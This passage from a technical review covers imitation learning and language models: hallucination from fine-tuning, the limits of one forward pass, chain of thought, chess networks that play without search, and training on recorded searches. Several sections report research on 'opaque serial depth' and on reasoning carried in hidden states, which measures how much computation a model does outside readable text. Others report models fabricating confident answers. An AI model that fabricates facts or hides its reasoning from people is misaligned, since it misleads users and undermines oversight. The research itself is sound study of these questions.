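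Shao and colleagues also show that the learner's total reward over $T$ steps falls below the expert's by at most $T^2(c\varepsilon\nu + 2\delta)$. The first term combines the learner's remaining training error $\varepsilon$ with factors for the noise and the weakness of the instrument. In the second term, $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge cannot be inferred from the history, and extra data won't reduce it. The method requires noise that simply adds to the action, and an upper limit on $k$ that users generally can't verify. Shao and colleagues warn that the method may not suit healthcare, where confounding is often more complicated.

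### Answers the model doesn't know

For a language model, the hidden factor is often what the writer knew. Leo Gao's 2021 forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* uses the same kind of sum as the formula for latent thoughts, but the hidden variable is information the learner lacks. Sampling from this sum gives the same results as guessing that information and then acting as if the guess were an observation. The clone that brakes in 30% of frames behaves as though it had heard a horn in those frames. A language model that imitates a well-informed writer will likewise fill in a plausible fact and state it with the writer's confidence. It will also ask too few questions, because the writer rarely needed to ask.

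John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 talk about fine-tuning. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one of his examples was a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. Fine-tuning on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to state what it learned in pretraining if it learned the name there, but to make up a name if it didn't. The people who write the answers can't tell which of these they are teaching, because they can't see what the model learned in pretraining.

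Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, notes that the model might simply memorise "Solo", which would be harmless but of little use. But fine-tuning is meant to teach behaviour that carries over to new questions, and this example teaches the model to make things up. Goldberg adds that training a small model on a larger model's answers has the same problem, and may also teach the small model to decline questions it could have answered. Both Schulman and Goldberg recommend reinforcement learning, which can penalise the model's own wrong answers.

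One reader of Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, found fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than after further training on human feedback. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model, and the argument still needed a direct test.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this question with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model that can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. It should then give the same kind of answer to new unfamiliar questions.

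They fine-tuned three versions on trivia questions. They trained the first on correct answers only, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model increasingly said so instead of guessing. The third had the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned at random, and its use of the phrase did not depend on how familiar a question was. In a multiple-choice test, when half the answers to unfamiliar training questions were B and half were C, the model split its guesses between B and C. The experiment is small, but it supports Schulman's account directly.

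Reinforcement learning didn't automatically solve the problem. With a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, the model learned to guess. When abstaining scored 0 instead, it learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores $5p - 3$ on average, so guessing is better than abstaining only when $p$ is above 60%.

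### A second source of wrong answers

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them, then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early. Its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. When the data consisted only of unknown facts, accuracy on the questions it had originally answered most reliably was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

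This result concerns a different mistake from the one Schulman describes, although researchers often cite it in support of him. Schulman predicts that a model will make up answers to questions it was never able to answer, whereas the best-known questions in this experiment are ones the model used to get right.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested what causes this forgetting. They taught a model up to a million made-up facts about which country a place is in. The places had either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. If the cause were a learned habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should reduce accuracy on real places by similar amounts. With a million facts, realistic names cut that accuracy by 39 percentage points, while codes cut it by at most 4. They conclude that new facts mostly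 interfere with stored facts about similar names. In a separate test on real facts, they penalised the model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. This reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2 and still let the model learn new facts.

That is good evidence against Schulman's explanation for forgetting. It does not undermine Kang and colleagues' result, because Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

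Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that may connect the two. They invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a birth year, and made all the training facts about one attribute new to the model. Accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. The drop was much smaller when the data kept some known facts of the same kind. The model also attended less to the person's name in the question, and adding a few known facts late in training largely reversed this. One reading is that when every fact of a given kind is unknown, the name doesn't help predict the answer, so the model learns to guess from the form of the question.

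### Fitting the answers to the learner

A language model seems to have some internal sign of whether it knows an answer, whereas the silent camera cannot detect which frames had a horn. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that even after fine-tuning had made a model fabricate answers, simple classifiers could still use its internal activity to separate questions it knew from those it didn't. Fine-tuning had mainly damaged the model's ability to express its uncertainty.

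Developers can use this signal to choose training data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on text derived from Wikipedia with models fine-tuned on their own writing, from which claims that a classifier of this kind judged false had been removed. When Mistral 7B wrote biographies, 76.6% of its claims were correct after training on its own filtered writing, compared with 54.9% after training on the Wikipedia text. The two versions' biographies were similarly detailed, and both versions declined to answer about equally often. The Wikipedia text was more accurate than the model's own writing, so the problem was probably that it contained facts the model hadn't learned.

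Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways of doing this on two newer small models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. Rewriting each training answer to keep only the claims the base model could consistently recall gave the largest gains in accuracy. It also improved the models' refusals on a test of questions they can't answer, which is the behaviour Schulman's argument was about. Because the rewritten answers are fitted to one model's recall, a developer who changes the base model has to check the data again.

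## Can a network give the result of a search without searching?

In the horn example, the learner had to guess because its input didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. A finished text can be just as hard to predict even when it includes every relevant fact. An author may spend an afternoon working out a number that takes a second to type. A language model learning from the text has to produce the same number in one forward pass, a single run of the input through a fixed stack of layers.

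### Predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) is a short essay about what a model must do to predict text without seeing the work that produced it. One example is a list on the web where each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list picked the primes and multiplied them. A model reads the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the next number, which is far more work when the primes are large. Researchers can copy the results of an experiment into a paper, but a model has to predict them. People also spend hours revising some prose, while GPT-4 had to predict each word of it using a fixed number of layers (Yudkowsky guessed 200).

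Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, so the writers' abilities don't limit the abilities that training rewards. One commenter on the essay objected that people also predict things, such as what their eyes will report next, and that this task isn't limited to human-level ability either. The commenter added that you can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what its loss function favours. Yudkowsky replied that he only meant to rebut the claim that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. That narrower argument seems right, but it doesn't show that any particular model will develop the abilities the task requires.

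A model that can't factor the product can lower its loss in easier ways. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so spreading the probability for the last digit evenly over those four digits instead of all ten cuts the loss on that digit from 2.30 to 1.39. The last digit of the second prime then adds no loss, because if the product ends in 1 and the first prime ends in 3, the second must end in 7. If the same list appears often enough in the training data, the model may memorise it. Kang and colleagues saw the first kind of shortcut in their trivia experiment, where models learned what answers to unfamiliar questions tended to look like.

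### What one pass can't compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer updates every position in the text at once, using the results of the layer below. In one pass through its layers, a transformer can therefore do a vast number of operations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit, because each new token becomes input for another pass.

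Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved formal versions of this idea in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They consider a transformer whose number of layers and numerical precision stay fixed as its input grows longer. If it has to answer without writing out intermediate steps, it can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which a reasonably small circuit of simple logic gates can solve when the longest path through the circuit has a fixed length. With $T$ written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can, even if every gate has to wait for the one before. But if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer still can't solve problems outside AC⁰.

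Suppose someone shuffles five cups 1,000 times and records each shuffle. A person would work out the final order by following the record one shuffle at a time. A network could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. But a longer record needs more rounds, and researchers commonly conjecture that no fixed number of layers can handle every length. Repeated squaring seems even harder to shorten. Starting from 3 and keeping only the last two digits, which are the remainder after dividing by 100, gives 9, 81, 61, 21 and so on. If the divisor is instead a large number whose factors are unknown, there seems to be no general way to skip ahead.

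Li and colleagues trained transformers on both kinds of task. Models that used written steps succeeded once the number of layers passed a small threshold, while those without them needed many layers or failed.

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow indefinitely, so they don't give the limit for a particular model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose bounding it with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts this depth at no more than 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, an open model from Google, with an input of 256,000 tokens. That is much larger than the number of layers because each layer contains many small operations in sequence. The figure is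 an upper bound, and training may leave most of that depth unused. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a related measure closely follows the number of layers in most open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years.

Testing models without written reasoning gives a lower bound on what they can do without it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes 43 benchmarks for this, with difficulty measured partly by how long people take to solve the questions. Models can also improve without extra serial steps. When *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition maths, the model got 45% right if it had to answer immediately. Inserting meaningless text, such as a row of numbers, before the answer raised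 this to 51%. The filler was fixed in advance, so it couldn't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer, but it presumably let the model do more computation in parallel.

### Within reach but hard to learn

A network may also be capable of a computation that training never finds. The standard example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Even a one-layer transformer can do it.

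*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies a version of the parity problem in which only some of the bits count, and the learner has to find out which. If 32 of 64 bits count, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible sets. Each training example gives the 64 bits and the correct answer, odd or even.

A learner that has found 31 of the 32 bits still does no better than guessing, because the missing bit is a one half the time, and whenever it is, the learner's answer is wrong. Neural networks learn by following the gradient, the direction of change that reduces the loss fastest, and here the gradient contains almost no information about which bits to add or drop. Kim and Suzuki prove that if the gradients contain tiny errors of the worst possible kind, no gradient-based method can learn the task in a practical number of updates.

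Now suppose the training data also show the intermediate steps. The demonstrator puts the 32 bits into pairs and records the parity of each pair, then combines those results in pairs, and so on, for 31 steps. At the first step, the learner only has to find which two of the 64 bits matter, out of 2,016 possible pairs. Kim and Suzuki prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can then learn the whole task in a single update, provided training supplies the correct earlier steps. If the model has to generate the steps itself, it can still learn quickly with extra data that let it check them.

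The answers already imply every fact in the written steps. Solving simultaneous equations from roughly as many examples as there are bits would reveal which bits count. With the car that had no microphone, by contrast, more recordings could never have revealed the horn. In the parity task, the steps allow neural network training to find the solution.

The proof covers one artificial task and a stripped-down transformer. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar contrast for the parity of all the input bits, with a favourable learning guarantee when the steps are shown and a much weaker one when they aren't. It notes that the more general claim that a whole class of functions needs written steps to be learned efficiently is still a conjecture.

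### Chess without search

Chess engines traditionally search through huge numbers of continuations, but a network can learn to play very well from the results of those searches alone. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess. They had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, searching for 50 milliseconds each time. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken about 24 years to produce one at a time.

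They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted estimate, without exploring any continuations.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the Stockfish setting that supplied its training data. Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training set. But the network was still weaker than the search it learned from. In a tournament between programs, it rated 412 points below that Stockfish setting, a gap at which the weaker player would expect to score about 9%.

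The program also had a weakness in won positions. Stockfish's estimates rated a forced mate in three and a forced mate in five as equally certain wins, so they didn't train the network to prefer the faster one. It could start one winning plan, switch to another and never finish either. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by using Stockfish to choose the move when the five best moves all had predicted chances above 99%, so the games on Lichess involved some search.

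A network trained on the results of a search might itself contain some form of search. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue between the forum writers habryka and dxu, dxu suggests this about AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose network learns to imitate its own searches. habryka points out that any such process would have to fit into one forward pass.

There is good evidence that a network like AlphaZero's looks ahead internally. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learns in the same way as AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied puzzles that Leela's network solves without search. A simple classifier could predict the best move two turns later from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Activity on the square where that later move would land also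 had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its current move.

Some positions, such as fortresses, may not require much looking ahead. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break, however long it tries. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network finds the only move that saves the game and correctly evaluates the position as a draw. A network that recognises the pattern can skip a very long calculation.

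### Reasoning in hidden states

A model can also take extra serial steps without writing any words, for example by feeding its internal state back in as the next input in place of a written step. This gives the model more depth, but it doesn't solve the learning problem.

In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2, a small older model, on school maths problems. When they trained it on final answers alone, the version with hidden steps did no better than a version with no steps. The training signal reached the first hidden step but faded over the later ones, so the model relied mostly on the first.

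Starting from written solutions and gradually removing the steps worked much better. In the first stage, a hidden step replaced the first written step, and the model still had to write the rest. The next stage replaced two, and so on until no written steps remained. At each stage, the hidden steps had to contain enough information to predict the next written step. Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher when another network could recover more of the original written steps from the hidden ones. The model needed the written reasoning only during training.

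Another method is to run the same layers repeatedly. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) examines Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with a four-layer block that can repeat any number of times. Cui and Ye ran the block 30 times on each of 260 multiple-choice questions, with the answers in 25 different orders, and recorded the model's preferred answer after every repeat. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first settled on "fish" and later changed to "echinoderm".

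Although nobody had trained it to backtrack, the model reversed itself in this way in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. The answer it dropped was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Its leading answer also kept changing for longer when the wrong options were plausible.

Cui and Ye conclude that revising makes the model more accurate, but their comparison can't establish this because the two groups contain different questions. Only 52% of reversals ended on the right answer. If the 34% is a relative gain, accuracy in the other cases was about 39%, and random guessing would score 25%. The study does show that a model can abandon a wrong answer without writing anything down. Huginn could do this because it had far more serial steps than its number of distinct layers suggests, so it isn't an example of a search done within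 an ordinary forward pass.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* covers a model that refines its text over many rounds instead of writing one token at a time. Designs like this could weaken the limits described above. The upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth is 608,016 if people can't interpret what passes from one round to the next, and 23,571 if they can. The first figure is 28.6 times the bound for the matching Gemma model.

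### What decides whether it works

Networks perform worse without search as the required calculation gets longer. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-layer Leela network without search on puzzles that end in a forced checkmate.

| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
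| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

The decline is gradual. Extra layers help up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters and found that the 8-layer network solved 79.5% of puzzles, the 16-layer network 81.3%, and the 32-layer network 79.5%. Something other than depth therefore limited the deeper networks on this task.

The form of the data made a bigger difference. In another comparison, a network that learned Stockfish's estimate for every legal move solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one that learned only the best move, as in ordinary behavioural cloning, solved 65.7%. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the first network had roughly 30 times as many training examples. When Ruoss and colleagues gave each method the same number of examples, the results largely confirmed that quantity was the main reason for the gap. Recording a search's estimates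 for the rejected moves therefore gives a network much more to learn from than recording only the chosen move, even without the steps that produced those estimates.

A network can find the right move in an earlier layer and still output the wrong one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the final output was wrong. Nearly the same selection rules gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. The later layers tended to replace a sacrifice or a check with a quieter, safer move. When the researchers altered the network's activity to counter this bias toward safe moves, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. The bias is probably useful in most of the positions the network trained on, but it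 overrides the right move in the rare ones where a sacrifice wins.

Such networks play less well in unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network on Stockfish's best moves and tested it on chess variants that were not in its training data. In Chess960, the back-row pieces start in a random order. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network still made legal moves 99.4% of the time in Chess960 and 96.0% in Horde, so what it had learned about the rules carried over. Its playing strength carried over less well. Against five weakened versions of an engine that searches, it came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde.

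Against opponents on Lichess, however, its rating in Chess960 was 1571, about the same as its 1550 in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that people also lose the benefit of memorised openings and familiar patterns when the pieces start on different squares. An engine that searches works out its moves from the new position the same way it does in standard chess.

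## Does training on recorded searches work better than training on solutions?

The chess networks learned from Stockfish's estimates without the calculations behind them. But when a program produces the demonstrations, researchers can save its whole search, then train one model on it and another on the solution alone. The model trained on searches usually solves more new problems, but its advantage is less certain when the other model can use as much computation to reach an answer.

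### Copying a search through a maze

Yang and colleagues call their version of this idea procedure cloning. Where a behavioural clone learns only $p(a \mid s)$, procedure cloning also covers the steps $x = (x_0, \dots, x_L)$ that the expert's program went through to find the action:

$$p(a, x \mid s) = p(x_0 \mid s)\left[\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(x_\ell \mid x_{<\ell}, s)\right] p(a \mid x, s)$$

The model predicts each step from the situation and the earlier steps, and predicts the action last. Training adds up the $-\log$ loss for all the predictions, so the model gets feedback on every step. The steps play the same role as the latent thought $z$ in the formula for human writing, but the program has recorded them, so training doesn't need to sum over everything the expert might have thought.

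In the maze experiment, the expert is breadth-first search. It visits every square one step from the agent, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Then it traces the path back to find the agent's first move. Suppose the agent is in the second square of a five-square corridor and the goal is in the fifth. The search marks the first and third squares, then the fourth, then the fifth, then traces the path back to the agent and returns "right". Yang and colleagues saved a picture of the marked squares each time the search expanded, and trained a network to predict each picture from the one before. In a new maze, the network generates its own pictures until the path gets back to the agent, and the agent makes the move marked there.

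Yang and colleagues trained on at most 40 mazes and tested on 10 new ones. In new 32 × 32 mazes, the behavioural clone never reached the goal, while they report 100% success for procedure cloning. The behavioural clone succeeded almost every time in the mazes it had trained on, so the network was large enough to fit them. Procedure cloning probably carried over to new mazes because it learns to mark the open squares next to those already marked, and this small step is the same in every maze.

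It also matters that the steps come before the action. Earlier researchers had used similar information as a side task, in which a network predicts the action and separately predicts the steps. That amounts to assuming

$$p(a, x \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\, p(x \mid s)$$

Predicting the marked squares as a side task helped in 16 × 16 mazes but not in 32 × 32 ones. A side task can help the network learn useful features of the map, but the predicted steps don't feed into the action, so the network still has to get from the map to the move directly. In procedure cloning, the final picture already contains the move, and the network only has to read it off.

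A record of the search can improve training even if it is incomplete. In a simulated task where two robot arms sweep a pile of particles into two bowls, the scripted expert first picks a target point, either the centre of the pile or one of the bowls. A policy that predicted this point before each movement got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the previous best method. In a set of simplified Atari games, the expert was a tree search, and the record kept only its best line of play, in reverse order from the goal. The policy trained on these records outplayed the search when the researchers made the controls unreliable. Neither record contains any failed attempts, so these results show that recording intermediate steps helps, but not whether recording mistakes does. Someone also has to decide which steps to record, and predicting them makes the policy slower.

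*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) trains an agent on thoughts written in English as well as on actions. The agent explores a grid of rooms to carry out instructions such as picking up a coloured key. One network writes a thought at each step, and a second uses it to choose an action. The agent learned faster than a behavioural clone and did better on longer and more complicated missions. A version with nearly the same design but no training on the thoughts did worse, so the extra network doesn't explain the gain.

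The thoughts in the training data were synthetic, although the paper's subtitle refers to "imitating human thinking". Fixed rules translated the internal state of a hand-written solver into phrases such as "open red door to explore". People who talk while they work leave things out and wander off the subject, so the results may not carry over to them. One problem that arose during development is likely to recur with human data. An early agent trained only on the solver's correct thoughts, and in tests it kept switching between wrong plans because it had never practised recovering from one. Cloned drivers are affected by the same distribution shift, but in their positions on the road instead of their thoughts. Hu and Clune fixed the problem by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training.

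### Learning from searches that fail

In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues deliberately kept the failed attempts. They used Countdown number puzzles, such as making 42 from 3, 4, 5 and 10. They generated 500,000 problems with four numbers and a target between 10 and 100, and ran a simple search program on each.

The programs used 12 strategies. Some were breadth-first and kept only the best one to five options at each stage. Others were depth-first, following one line of moves to its end before going back to try another. Each strategy used one of two rough measures of progress: the distance from the sum of the remaining numbers to the target, or to one of the target's factors. The searches reached a solution only 57% of the time.

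Gandhi and colleagues wrote out each search as one long piece of text. In one example, the task is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The text lists 30 intermediate sets of numbers before reaching 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. The clean solution to the same puzzle contains only 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

They then trained two transformers from scratch, each with 250 million parameters. One learned from the searches, of which only about 285,000 contained a correct solution. The other learned from correct solutions to all 500,000 problems. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions.

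The better model was still slightly less accurate than the search programs. But the programs used ordinary code to do the sums and keep track of the options, whereas the model had to do both in text and made about two arithmetic mistakes per search. Its searches also didn't closely follow any one of the 12 strategies.

Further training improved the model's accuracy. One method, STaR, has the model attempt many problems, then fine-tunes it on the searches that succeeded. Three rounds of this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with a reward for short, correct searches raised it by about 6. The improved models solved around 36% of 10,000 training problems that the original searches had failed to solve, and about 4% of another 10,000 that none of the 12 strategies could solve. The 4% is better evidence that the models had surpassed the strategies they were trained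 on, because a different strategy might have solved many of the problems in the first group.

### One long search or many short attempts

A search is much longer than a solution, so the model trained on searches did far more computation before it answered. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of model using the same amount of computation for each. One model learned from depth-first searches and writes a single long search. The other learned only the correct path from each successful search, and it makes many short, independent attempts at a problem, succeeding if any of them is right.

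Many short attempts take less computation than one long search with the same total number of tokens, because a transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones in the same text. A search of 4,000 tokens requires about 8 million of these comparisons in each layer, while 20 attempts of 200 tokens require about 400,000 in total.

On Countdown, the short attempts consistently beat the long search at equal computation, but the long search consistently won on hard Sudoku puzzles, with about 20 of the 81 squares filled in at the start.

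One reason Qin and colleagues give for the Countdown result is that the model trained on searches copied the search program's bad habits as well as its good ones. It tended to make the most mistakes on the same problems as the program, whereas the model trained on solutions found most of its solutions within ten attempts. Increasing the search-trained model's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, probably because it was already close to the limit set by its training data. Training it on a mixture of 32 search strategies did help, but it still didn't overtake the model trained on solutions.

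The other reason is that the searches spelled out every step, including steps the network could have worked out internally. A model trained on searches with one intermediate step left out solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original, although it missed 19 that the original had solved. Its total was roughly level with that of the short attempts. Developers who record searches therefore have to decide how much detail is useful to the learner.

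The difference between the two games seems to come mainly from the number of moves. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty squares. A model that picks the right move 90% of the time and can't go back would get three moves right in 73% of attempts, but 50 moves right in only about 0.5%. It would need around 200 attempts on average to solve a 50-move puzzle.

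To test this explanation, Qin and colleagues joined Countdown problems in pairs, which reduced the advantage of short attempts and sometimes reversed it. Easier Sudoku puzzles reduced the long search's advantage for the larger of two models, but the result for the smaller model was unclear. The quality of the recorded searches may also have mattered, because the Sudoku program solved 98% of its puzzles and the Countdown program solved only 57%.

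Making many attempts also requires a way to recognise the right one. That is easy in both games but much harder for something like a research plan. When the researchers instead took the model's most common Countdown answer, accuracy was about the same as for a single attempt, partly because a Countdown problem often has several correct solutions, which split the vote.

Reinforcement learning helped the model trained on searches more than the model trained on solutions. With its full budget of 4,096 tokens, the search-trained model went from solving about half of the test problems to nearly 70%, well above the program it had learned from. After the same training, the solution-trained model solved over 40% of problems on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that further attempts added little. Before reinforcement learning, it could already solve all of those problems within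 64 attempts.

These gains only brought the long search roughly level with what the short attempts had achieved before reinforcement learning. On Countdown, recorded searches were therefore a worse way to get answers from a model trained by imitation alone, but a better starting point for more training.

### Adding the solution to a failed search

A known solution can also improve a recorded search. In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) gave a model trained on searches the first correct move as a hint. It then solved 73% of the training problems, and with two correct moves it solved 92%. But the searches produced with these hints were unlike what the model would have written itself, and Moon and colleagues worried that fine-tuning on them could damage its ability to search.

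The method inserts correct moves into the model's own failed searches. In the 42 puzzle, a failed search might try 3 × 4 and then 10 × 5 as first moves. The method might replace 10 × 5 with 10 × 4, delete everything after it and let the model continue from 40, 3 and 5. If the model still doesn't find 5 − 3 = 2, the method inserts that too. It then fine-tunes the model on the successful searches.

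With reinforcement learning added, the model solved 75% of problems with familiar targets and 73% with new ones. With reinforcement learning but without the inserted moves, it solved 65% to 66%. Adding a reward for each correct intermediate move raised those scores by less than one percentage point, so the way the model received the solution made a large difference. But the edited searches, like the original solution sheet, don't explain why anyone would choose 10 × 4.

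### Models that search without being shown how

These studies trained small models on searches that researchers generated for the purpose. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, often abandon one approach in their chains of thought and try another, so it is less clear that anyone needs to record searches.

The same training doesn't lead every model to check its work and backtrack. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two small open models given identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen checked its work and backtracked fairly often, while Llama rarely did. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that turns up in successful attempts, so there was less checking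 and backtracking for it to strengthen in Llama.

Llama matched Qwen when it was first fine-tuned on examples of backtracking. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones, but meaningless filler of the same length did not help. Llama also caught up after extra pretraining on mathematical web text filtered to contain more checking and backtracking. A model that appears to search unprompted may therefore be building on the small amount of searching that people wrote down.

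Harder problems seem to need more explicit examples. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, fine-tuned models on artificial searches with a fixed number of wrong turns, then applied reinforcement learning. Besides Countdown and Sudoku, they used Arc 1D, an easier puzzle about how a row of cells changes. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got these results:

| Wrong turns in each example | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
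|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| One | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

The best number of wrong turns was zero for Arc 1D, one for Countdown and five for Sudoku. The exact numbers are probably unreliable, since a smaller Qwen model scored 28.9% on Sudoku with five wrong turns but 0% with one or ten. Reinforcement learning without any examples failed on Sudoku. The reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for a wrong answer in the right format.

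Developers can also train a model on its own mistakes. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a model on correct solutions, then let it explore while a checker identifies the branches that fail. Each failure becomes a training example in which the right action is to go back to an earlier step. The program running the model then deletes the failed branch and can leave a short note about what went wrong, because the model may otherwise repeat the mistake.

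They compared this with fine-tuning on correct solutions alone. The biggest gain, 72.7 percentage points, was on a maze-like task where the model could see only the exits from its current position. Nobody could avoid wrong turns in such a maze, and the correct paths contain no examples of turning back. The gain was 13 points on Blocksworld, a task about rearranging stacks of blocks. The whole problem is visible from the start in Blocksworld, so a good enough planner could avoid mistakes.

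Training on another solver's reasoning can make a model backtrack less. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compares a model after reinforcement learning with the same model after fine-tuning on written demonstrations. Reinforcement learning left the total amount of backtracking about the same but shifted it towards problems the model could solve. Fine-tuning lengthened the average reasoning trace from 7,148 to 8,361 tokens, yet the model backtracked less. The model seems to have copied the length of the demonstrations without learning to correct itself.

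It is still unclear in reinforcement learning whether one long search is better than several attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with a series in which the model could see its previous answers. Several reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5, were tested on competition mathematics and programming. Independent attempts did better, even though a model that sees its earlier work has more information.

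Attempts made in series seem to have done worse than independent ones mainly because models explored less once their input included an earlier answer. They wrote shorter reasoning and often repeated themselves. On one problem, a model's seventh and eighth attempts used the same faulty argument to reach 147, when the answer was 735. The longer input didn't seem to be the cause, because putting 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a question did not lower accuracy. Voting over the independent attempts didn't alone explain the gap either, because voting over the answers in a series as well did not close it.

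There is evidence on the other side too. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that, in several open models, attempts that build on earlier ones beat independent attempts with the same amount of computation and no extra training. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares two versions of the same Qwen model on programming tests, giving the reasoning version one attempt and the ordinary version eight. On one test, the reasoning version was 1.3 points more accurate and 1.64 times as fast. On another, the ordinary version was 1.3 points more accurate and took about as long. On a third, accuracy was almost equal, but the ordinary version took less than half the time.

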